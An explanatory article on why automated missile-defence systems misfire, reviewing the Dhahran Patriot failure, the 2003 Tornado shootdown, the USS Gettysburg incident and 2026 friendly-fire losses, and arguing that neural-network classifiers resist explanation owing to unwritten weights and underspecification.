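# Explaining the misfires of automated defensive systems that use machine learning

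## Automated defensive systems, learned components and misfires

An automated defensive system is a machine, or a network of machines, that detects a threat and acts against it faster than people could alone. The best-known examples are missile defences on ships and on land, which use radar to find incoming missiles, aircraft and drones and fire interceptors at them. In civilian life, automatic emergency braking stops a car when its sensors detect an obstacle and the driver has not reacted. Automated network defence blocks traffic, or disconnects a computer from its network, when software flags an intrusion.

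Automated defensive systems sometimes act against something harmless or fail to act against a real threat. For most of these systems' history, investigators could look for the cause in criteria that engineers had written down. Some parts of newer systems instead learn their behaviour from data, so when they err, there is no written criterion to check. Investigators have to reconstruct the cause by other methods, and how much those methods can explain is still an open question.

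As far as the open record shows, no public investigation up to December 2026 has attributed a missile-defence misfire to a component trained on data. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from misfires of older systems with written rules, experiments on comparable software, and investigations of trained systems in other fields.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the act of firing at a detected object or otherwise acting against it. The object might be a missile flying just above the waves towards a warship with an air-defence radar.

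The radar first detects an echo that stands out from sea and weather. A single echo gives little information, so software links successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. To classify the object, the system compares the track's speed, height, course and echo with those typical of aircraft, missiles, drones and birds. It may also send an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Threat assessment then ranks the track by where the object is heading and how soon it will arrive. If the track ranks high enough, the system assigns a weapon before anything is fired, working out which launcher can reach the object in time and whether to keep that interceptor for a more serious threat.

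Errors in this chain pass from one step to the next. For example, if the radar merges two aircraft into one track, every later step works on an object that does not exist.

A crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile flying at wave height, as some invented but plausible round numbers show. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is perhaps 27 kilometres away. If the crew wants to hit it no closer than 9 kilometres, the interceptor might need 10 seconds to fly that far. A missile at 900 metres per second covers the 18 kilometres in between in 20 seconds, which leaves 10 seconds for everything before launch. At 300 metres per second it takes 60 seconds, which leaves 50.

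Military buyers now write such limits into their requests. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to sort missile and space threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The office also complained that existing tools have difficulty distinguishing closely spaced objects.

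The problem gets worse as the number of missiles grows. Golden Dome, the shield the United States plans for its own territory, would have to sort hundreds of launches in a large attack and match each to an interceptor. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) supports the programme but still concludes that there would be "no time for a human decision on each shot".

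### Where the person stands

The current US policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may track, identify and rank targets and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further input. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that a person can intervene and end an engagement.

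Most other discussions speak of a person "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. If the operator does nothing, a semi-autonomous system holds its fire, while a supervised one shoots.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires three senior officials to approve a new weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that protect bases or crewed ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they target objects and not people. Missile defences that qualify can therefore skip this review and fire without prior approval of each shot, as long as an operator can veto, even though operators have the least time to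 do so in this setting. These rules may change, because a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

The mode is often chosen on the day, too. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", while its chief executive described operators who must approve each engagement. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant object that this describes an adjustable level of automation without settling who adjusts it. They consider Israel's civil warning service a better model. Its radar detections can set off an alarm within seconds without human approval, because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands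 of real launches.

The first facts to establish about a misfire therefore include which mode the system was in and who set it. These facts are also relevant to how many people were watching. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who hopes that "smart fire control" will cut the crew needed from a dozen people to two.

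### What counts as a misfire

An automated defensive system misfires when it engages the wrong object or fails to engage a real threat. This differs from the sense in gunnery, where a misfire is a round that fails to go off.

Wrong engagements get the most attention because they can kill friendly forces or bystanders. A Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024. The Pentagon uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

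Missed threats are harder to study because a system that does nothing may leave little to examine. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and the base launched no interceptor. Gopalaswamy and Dant classify this as a failure to tell the two drones apart, and their account involves no learned component.

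A weapon can also malfunction after a correct decision, for example when a rocket motor fails or a fin jams. To the people under attack, this looks the same as a missed threat, but the cause is a hardware fault, and investigators need to rule that out before they examine the software that classified the track.

Not every friendly-fire incident is a misfire by an automated system. On 2 March 2026, during the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. The US military said at first that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible. If a pilot fired, this was a human misidentification, although the phrase "air defenses" might suggest an automated system.

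Wrong engagements and missed threats are tied together by a threshold. Suppose a system gives each track a probability *p* of being a real threat. Let *W* be the cost of engaging a harmless object and *M* the cost of letting a real threat through. Firing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which works out as

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold for firing is 0.5. If a missed threat is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the system will fire at some tracks that are probably harmless. Real systems are more complicated, but they involve the same trade-off, and the Pentagon accepts it openly. Under the directive, minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A wrong engagement can therefore result from a good estimate and a low threshold, in which case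 the explanation lies in a human judgement about how bad each error is.

### Written rules and learned components

A written classification rule might label an object a missile if it flies faster than 600 metres per second, is descending, and gives no IFF reply. Somebody chose the figure of 600, and an investigator can find the rule, ask why it is there, and work out by hand how it applies to any given track.

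A learned component does the same job with numbers that nobody chose. It is usually a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers. In a common design, each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For example, a unit might have two inputs, speed and rate of descent, both scaled from 0 to 1, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A fast track with speed 0.9 and descent 0.5 gives 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8, which the unit passes on. A slow track with speed 0.2 and the same descent gives 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.6, so the unit passes on zero.

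The outputs 0.8 and 0 are activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing one input. They differ from track to track, although the network used the same weights both times. Each layer passes its activations to the next, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as missile, aircraft or bird.

Training sets the weights. Engineers start with random values, run the network on an example whose right answer they have, and measure the error *E*. For each weight *w* they compute how *E* would change if *w* rose slightly, and then shift the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

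new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*,

where *η* is a small step size. They repeat this over a great many examples. The engineers pick the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, so their choices shape the result heavily. But they never write down anything like "600 metres per second", and the finished network need not contain a number that plays that part.

A learned component is rarely the whole system; it works alongside radar hardware, written rules, thresholds and operators. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), urge people to treat such weapons as "systems of systems" and to look beyond the AI parts. They add that hidden interactions between parts can create risks, and that this may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.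 When a system that contains a neural network misfires, the cause may therefore lie outside the network.

### Learned components in missile defence, 2025 and 2026

Much of the public information comes from manufacturers with products to sell, and it mixes present fact with ambition.

The most specific claim concerns Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, which connects radars to missile launchers. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (April 2026) says mission data goes to the company's AI centre, where specialists process it with machine-learning tools and use the results to update "weights" files. The company says the updates help the radar better separate true threats from other tracks, and that work that used to take weeks by hand now takes hours.

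If that is right, a learned component already influences classification on a fielded system, though how strongly is unclear. Lockheed Martin does not say what type of model it uses, how many ships are involved, or how much a firing decision depends on these files. The remark about manual work suggests that people once tuned the same settings by hand, so "weights" may cover more than a neural network. The processing happens ashore for now, but the company and the Navy want to move it on board, which the company expects would bring updates close to real time. Each update would replace the values an investigator needs.

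The Pentagon's directive also requires tests to confirm that AI-based autonomy software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", but it requires new checks that changes have not degraded critical safety features.

It is less clear whether the PAC-3, an interceptor that Patriot batteries fire, carries a learned component. Lockheed Martin (2025) states that "every PAC-3 ever fielded has featured an embedded AI software component". This does not settle the question, because companies have long used "AI" for software with hand-written logic, and the statement covers the PAC-3 from the beginning of the programme. The company presents machine learning as a future capability, saying that it is investing its own money and that the interceptor "will be able to" adapt to a threat's behaviour in flight.

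Golden Dome is even further off. Defense One obtained Pentagon slides from an August 2025 industry meeting that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what it would mean in practice. According to the same article, some functions, such as target warning, already have AI elements. A year later the programme had held its first two large tests, which dealt with command software and the links between sensors and weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the Pentagon had still not disclosed the architecture, and money for further tests was uncertain. Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contract awards for the rule that would connect sensor to shooter, or a test to prove it, and found neither.

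The software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in September 2026 is also only planned. It would produce "confidence-scored alerts" for analysts, supervisors or fully automated workflows. Peck also lists partnerships to bring AI into missile defence, between Northrop Grumman and Camgian and between BAE and Scale AI, but these don't show that any component has been fielded.

### Predictable, understandable, traceable, explained

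People who ask for an "explainable" weapon may want different things. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, distinguishes predictability, which means that a system does what people expect, from understandability, which means that it does so for intelligible reasons. As Spazian and colleagues summarise the study, both vary with the surroundings and the capacity of the people involved, so a system that its designers understand on a test range may baffle a crew in a crowded strait.

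A system can be predictable without being understandable. A network might label every track correctly through years of trials, which would make it predictable at least under those conditions, even if nobody could explain how it produced the labels. Written rules can be easy to understand one by one and still surprise the people who wrote them when several interact.

Testing catches some failures of autonomous systems in advance, but no amount of it can catch them all. Holland Michel put this more strongly when UNIDIR released a later report on data problems, calling the systems' failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Because some failures can't be predicted, it is important to understand them afterwards. Spazian and colleagues write that a review after use has to establish why the system behaved as it did, why the effects followed, and whether the people responsible could reasonably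 have anticipated them.

Traceability, one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Even with a fully traceable system, an investigator might be able to identify every training example and software version and still not know why the network scored a particular track as a missile.

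A post-hoc explanation is meant to fill that gap. It is an account of a decision, produced afterwards by a separate method, so it can be clear and plausible but wrong. An investigator has to test it against the system's actual behaviour before relying on it.

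## Misfires of systems with written rules

Investigators of older air and missile defences could read the code and tables behind a decision, and some of their explanations are good enough to serve as a standard for judging explanations of learned components. Three cases have a detailed public record: a missile that a Patriot battery missed in 1991, a British aircraft that another Patriot battery shot down in 2003, and a US Navy fighter that the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down in 2024. None of the published findings mentions a component trained on data.

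### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not try to intercept it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviewed the failure at the request of a House subcommittee. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer converted the time.

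A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the system calculates where the object should be when the radar next looks and sets a window there, called the "range gate". It then processes only echoes inside that window. An echo there confirms that the object is a Scud, and the system fires if the Scud is within range. If the window is in the wrong place, the system gets no confirmation and does not fire.

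To place the window, the computer needs the object's velocity and the time since the last detection. In simplified form,

predicted position = last position + velocity × elapsed time,

so an error in the elapsed time moves the window by the velocity times the error. A Scud flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, or nearly 1,700 metres per second. At that speed an error of a tenth of a second moves the window by almost 170 metres.

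The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started, and the program multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimal. The binary digits run 0.000110011001100… without end, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the loss at about 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

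That is tiny, but it adds up. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, and the error grows to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO calculated how far the window would move after different running times:

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
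| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Data that Israeli forces recorded from their own Patriots support the calculation. They showed that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, the Army office that maintained the software, said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. At a constant rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours and 250% after 100 hours. The distances in metres are less certain, because they imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere. At the slower speed, the final shift would be about 575 metres, which does not change the conclusion.

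This account still had a gap. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992), Skeel pointed out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the absolute time. If the computer converts both times in the same slightly wrong way, the errors almost cancel. The interval is then off by only about 0.0001%, far too little to lose a missile.

Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made further inquiries and found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion during the Gulf deployment. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. Suppose that two pulses arrive one second apart after 100 hours. The old conversion puts them at 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds, so the difference is still one second. If the old conversion handles the first pulse and the new one handles the second, the times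 are 359,999.6567 and 360,001.0000, and the computer calculates a difference of 1.3433 seconds.

Skeel does not name the people he asked, and GAO does not mention the missing calls. But anyone can check the arithmetic behind his objection, and GAO's count of six software modifications during the conflict fits his account. Both explanations involve the same lost digits, but they imply different repairs. If GAO's account were complete, the program would have needed a more accurate conversion. On Skeel's account, it needed to use the same conversion everywhere, and even the less accurate one would have worked.

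To check the Army's analysis, GAO staff read a description of the computer's architecture, the assembly-language programs for surveillance, tracking and engagement, and the machine instructions that caused the error. They also checked the Army's correction by doing the key calculations themselves. Recorded data were scarce because the Patriot had no built-in recorder and US commanders had decided against portable ones, fearing that these might shut the system down. But investigators could still calculate the error from the code and the length of time the system had been running.

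Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, would have prevented the failure. The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials had not used the Israeli data to work out the limit, and they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. Engineers originally designed the Patriot to fight aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

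A restart would have let the battery track the Scud, but its missiles might still have missed. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Twelve years later, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery made the opposite error. On the night of 22 March 2003, one of its missiles hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so might have been aimed at the battery.

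The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

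Because the classification criteria were written down, the board could say what was wrong with them. They were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and an ordinary descent towards an airfield satisfied them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The computer applied these poor criteria correctly, and the board found no error in it like the one at Dhahran, where the program had calculated something its programmers did not intend.

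The board also considered factors other than the software. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The board added that instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

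Much of this reduces to a chain of conditions, each of which the engagement needed:

flight profile fits the criteria AND no valid IFF reply arrives AND the crew fires before the track changes.

If any one of these factors had been absent, the Tornado would probably have survived, so it is somewhat arbitrary to call one of them the cause. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The public summary of a separate investigation by the US military's Central Command (CENTCOM) had a narrower emphasis. According to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), CENTCOM officials said that a failure of the aircraft's transponder led the Patriot system to misidentify it. This explanation is compatible with the British findings, but it omits the finding that the criteria were too broad.

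Nobody established for certain why the Tornado did not answer. Ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before engine start, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. Investigators then learned that certain power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning, and the board concluded by elimination that a power failure was the "most likely" explanation. It recommended more research into how the equipment fails.

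This uncertainty makes it unclear what would have prevented the shootdown. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but its crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might have saved the Tornado if only its Mode 4 had failed, but not if its whole transponder had lost power. The board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely, which seems about as much as the evidence supports.

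An incomplete explanation can still support a good remedy. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that an air-defence or control authority test every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the cockpit warning work for every type of failure. Neither recommendation depends on the missing part of the explanation.

In April 2003 a Patriot missile also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It described a largely automatic operating protocol and operators who had learned to trust the software. It accepted that a heavy missile attack would call for such a design, but recommended more operator involvement and control. Its description matches the RAF board's finding about training. An operator who defers to the display does little independent checking, so explaining why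 the operator fired mostly requires explaining why the software classified the track as it did.

### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other. The Houthis, the Yemeni group that US forces were fighting, had launched drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the carrier's group that night. The people in the cruiser's combat information centre mistook the jets for more cruise missiles.

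The Navy published its investigation a year later, on 4 December 2025 (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). In this case the captain decided to fire, but he relied on a picture of the airspace supplied by automated equipment, the Aegis combat system and the systems around it.

That picture was poor, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists many faults that the investigation found. The ship's IFF system failed intermittently in several ways, including displaying old replies and failing to match replies to the right tracks. Link 16, the datalink over which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks. The *Gettysburg* had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An early-warning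 aircraft overhead had radar problems too.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. on the night of the shootdown, by the military's standard clock. The ship fired at 11:25 and 11:26. Observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

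This belief mattered because the meaning of a missing IFF reply depends on whether the equipment works. Suppose that a crew thinks a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and that missiles never reply. If the system picks up 98% of friendly replies, a track with no detected reply has about a 2% chance of being friendly (0.02 ÷ 1.02). If the system misses half of the replies, the chance is 33% (0.5 ÷ 1.5). These numbers are invented, but they show how a crew unaware of a fault can reason sensibly from the display and still greatly underestimate the chance that a track is friendly.

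The investigation still put most of the blame on the captain. It called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to the crew, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). It also criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Training was part of the problem. TWZ reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning the air strikes the jets were returning from.

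Not every failure in the report helps to explain the shootdown. For example, the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The crew had targeted a third Super Hornet, so the delay could have been disastrous if the ship had continued firing. But the *Gettysburg* launched both missiles within about a minute of each other, so even a much faster order would probably have come too late for the first jet and perhaps for the second.

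The software faults went beyond one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was present "across the board", and another said the service had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident. The officers spoke of "software code issues" that engineers could find and fix. They did not say how much of that money went to the IFF fault, so the sum doesn't measure how much the software contributed to the shootdown.

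People outside the Navy cannot check the full explanation. The investigation runs to 152 pages, but Air Force Times reports that the Navy redacted many of the conclusions, and Breaking Defense calls it the most heavily redacted of the four reports released that day. Press accounts of the public version show that the jets lost their friendly label and that the crew took them for missiles, but they don't explain in technical detail how the system and the crew went from classifying the jets as "unknown" to classifying them as "cruise missile".

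### A three-part standard

In all three cases, investigators could read the criterion behind the decision, find a fault, and name a change that would have prevented the misfire or at least made it much less likely. A good explanation of a misfire consists of these three parts. The table lists them for each case, along with the questions that remained open.

| | Dhahran, 1991 | Tornado, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
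|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | An echo must appear inside the predicted window | The flight profile fits an anti-radiation missile and there is no IFF reply | Procedures for identifying a track and deciding to fire |
| Fault | Inconsistent conversion of clock time | Criteria too broad; transponder silent | Faulty IFF and datalink; a crew unaware of the IFF fault; a poor decision |
| Preventive change | A restart or a consistent conversion | A working IFF reply | Working IFF, or proper checks before firing |
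| Open question | Whether the interceptor would have hit | Why the transponder was silent | How an "unknown" track became a "missile", at least for the public |

The criterion is least clear-cut for the *Gettysburg*, because nobody can read a captain's judgement the way GAO read the Patriot's code. Investigators could still compare his actions with the Navy's procedures and the information he had, and they could interview him. He told them, for instance, that he had been surprised when commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence that evening.

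Each part of the standard is a check on the others. The lost digits at Dhahran were a real fault, but Skeel showed that they could not account for the size of the error without an explanation of why the resulting errors failed to cancel. So besides identifying a plausible fault in the right part of the system, an explanation has to show that the fault would produce the failure that actually happened.

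These explanations were incomplete even though the systems had written rules, because hardware failed without leaving clear evidence, people misunderstood their equipment, and the Navy kept some of its findings secret. It is fair to expect investigators explaining a learned component to come as close to the three parts as these accounts did and to be as open about what they leave out, but it would be unreasonable to demand more.

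### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

No one can explain much about a misfire until the basic facts are public, as with the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. They were lost during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six crew members survived. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation.

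The *Wall Street Journal* was one of the outlets that pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter instead. It cited three people familiar with initial reports, who blamed a single F/A-18 that had fired three missiles. Rogoway (2026), the editor of the defence site TWZ, could not confirm this independently but found it plausible, because one of the jets had lost its tail fins and was on fire, and every crew member had escaped. This suggested the small warheads of air-to-air missiles, though he did not rule out a larger missile from the ground. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* reports that CENTCOM did not specify whether the weapons came from the air or the ground.

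Commentary about AI appeared almost immediately. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected the losses with a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. It said the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, but named no source for this. It also said the public might never learn whether software, human error or both were responsible. The essay gave no evidence that a learned component was involved in the decision.

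Its main puzzle was why a Patriot, which in the Gulf mostly guards against ballistic missiles, would mistake an F-15 for one. The question is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that AI was involved, because in 2003 a Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile using criteria that people had written. And if a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the Patriot's software played no part in the incident.

To attribute the losses to AI, an investigator would first have to establish which weapon fired, then show that a learned component helped to identify its targets, that the component misidentified these aircraft, and that a correct output would have prevented the shots. The public record does not yet get past the first step. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause.

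The same caution applies to an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that CENTCOM gave a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" two days later. The pilot ejected and survived, and it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, reports that the Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new term could refer to a pilot's mistake as well as a fault in a targeting system. The military had not released its full findings by 7 December.

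## Why nobody can state the rule a network has learned

The RAF board could read the criteria by which a Patriot battery took a Tornado for a missile. If a neural network had made that classification, there would have been no such criteria to read, and the network could not have supplied them. The argument for this claim has four premises:

1. A network computes its decision from weights that nobody wrote.
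2. Training largely settles a network's outputs on the training data, but many different functions fit those data and give different outputs on new inputs.
3. Misfires tend to happen on inputs unlike the training data.
4. A classifier keeps no separate record of its reasons that it could report.

Investigators therefore cannot get an explanation of a misfire from the learned classifier itself. This argument does not settle how much they could learn by experimenting on it. The argument rests mainly on the claims about weights and records. The claims about training and unusual inputs explain why investigators can't simply find the missing explanation in the training data and test results.

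### Weights that nobody wrote

A rule can be readable even when training has set its weights. If a learned component had only two weights, one for speed and one for rate of descent, anyone could see how much each counted. It would be easier to understand than most hand-written programs.

The rule is hard to state partly because networks are so large. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports that ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, has 25.5 million parameters. Reading one per second without stopping would take 295 days, and the reader still wouldn't know what the parameters do together.

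A fault can be hard to find even in a small model. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model's predictions were then wrong for many children in the test data. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, so Koh and Liang could look up the weight for being a child. That weight did not stand out, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights.

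An engineer with a network's weights and the recorded input can repeat every multiplication and get the same score, which makes it possible to rerun a misfire. But the list of multiplications does not show which property of the object mattered or where the mistake was. The machine instructions that GAO read after Dhahran had a known purpose, so GAO could compare what they did with what they were supposed to do. Engineers specify the right output for a network but not the value of any single weight, so the network can produce a wrong answer even when no step in its arithmetic can be called wrong.

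Large hand-written programs are also hard to understand. No single engineer understands all of Aegis, and the Patriot's programmers did not apply their own correction everywhere it was needed. Hand-written programs and networks differ partly in degree, and a program with thousands of hand-tuned thresholds might be as hard to explain as a network. But programmers usually divide their work into parts with names and purposes, so investigators can set most of the parts aside and test the relevant one separately. In a network, they would first have to find out whether such parts exist, because training does not label them.

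### Two networks with the same score

Suppose that a navy trains two networks to distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft. In all of its recordings, the missiles fly over open sea and the aircraft fly over the coast. Network A comes to rely on the shape of the object and network B on the background. Both label 990 of 1,000 test recordings correctly. Apart from those few errors, they behave like this:

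| Object | Background | In the recordings? | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Sea | Yes | Missile | Missile |
| Aircraft | Coast | Yes | Aircraft | Aircraft |
| Aircraft | Sea | No | Aircraft | Missile |
| Missile | Coast | No | Missile | Aircraft |

If the navy installs network B, its ships may fire at a friendly jet returning over the sea and ignore a missile crossing the coast. Nobody could have foreseen these errors from the training data or the test scores. After the misfire, the navy would know that the network had labelled a jet as a missile, but the output would look the same if the network had relied on the jet's speed or on a flaw in the radar image. To identify the background as the cause, someone would have to separate the effect of the aircraft or missile from that of its background, for example by showing the network the same jet over land.

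Researchers call this problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. This matters when those predictors behave differently on data from other sources.

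They showed this with real networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. The spread depended on the type of alteration and was much smaller for changes in brightness.

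D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two copies gave different labels to the same image. The copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of this increase is expected, because the copies mislabeled about three-quarters of the ObjectNet photographs and could choose different wrong labels. But their accuracy on ObjectNet varied more than random errors would explain. Copies of a larger and better network disagreed less often, on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of those in ObjectNet.

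The 16% matters to the argument because those photographs were new but not unusual. Training can leave the output undetermined even on familiar kinds of input.

More testing of the same kind would not help the navy choose between its networks. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) concludes that, without additional assumptions, accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the model that will work best on unfamiliar data. The navy would have to assume that shape is the right cue and then test whether each network uses it.

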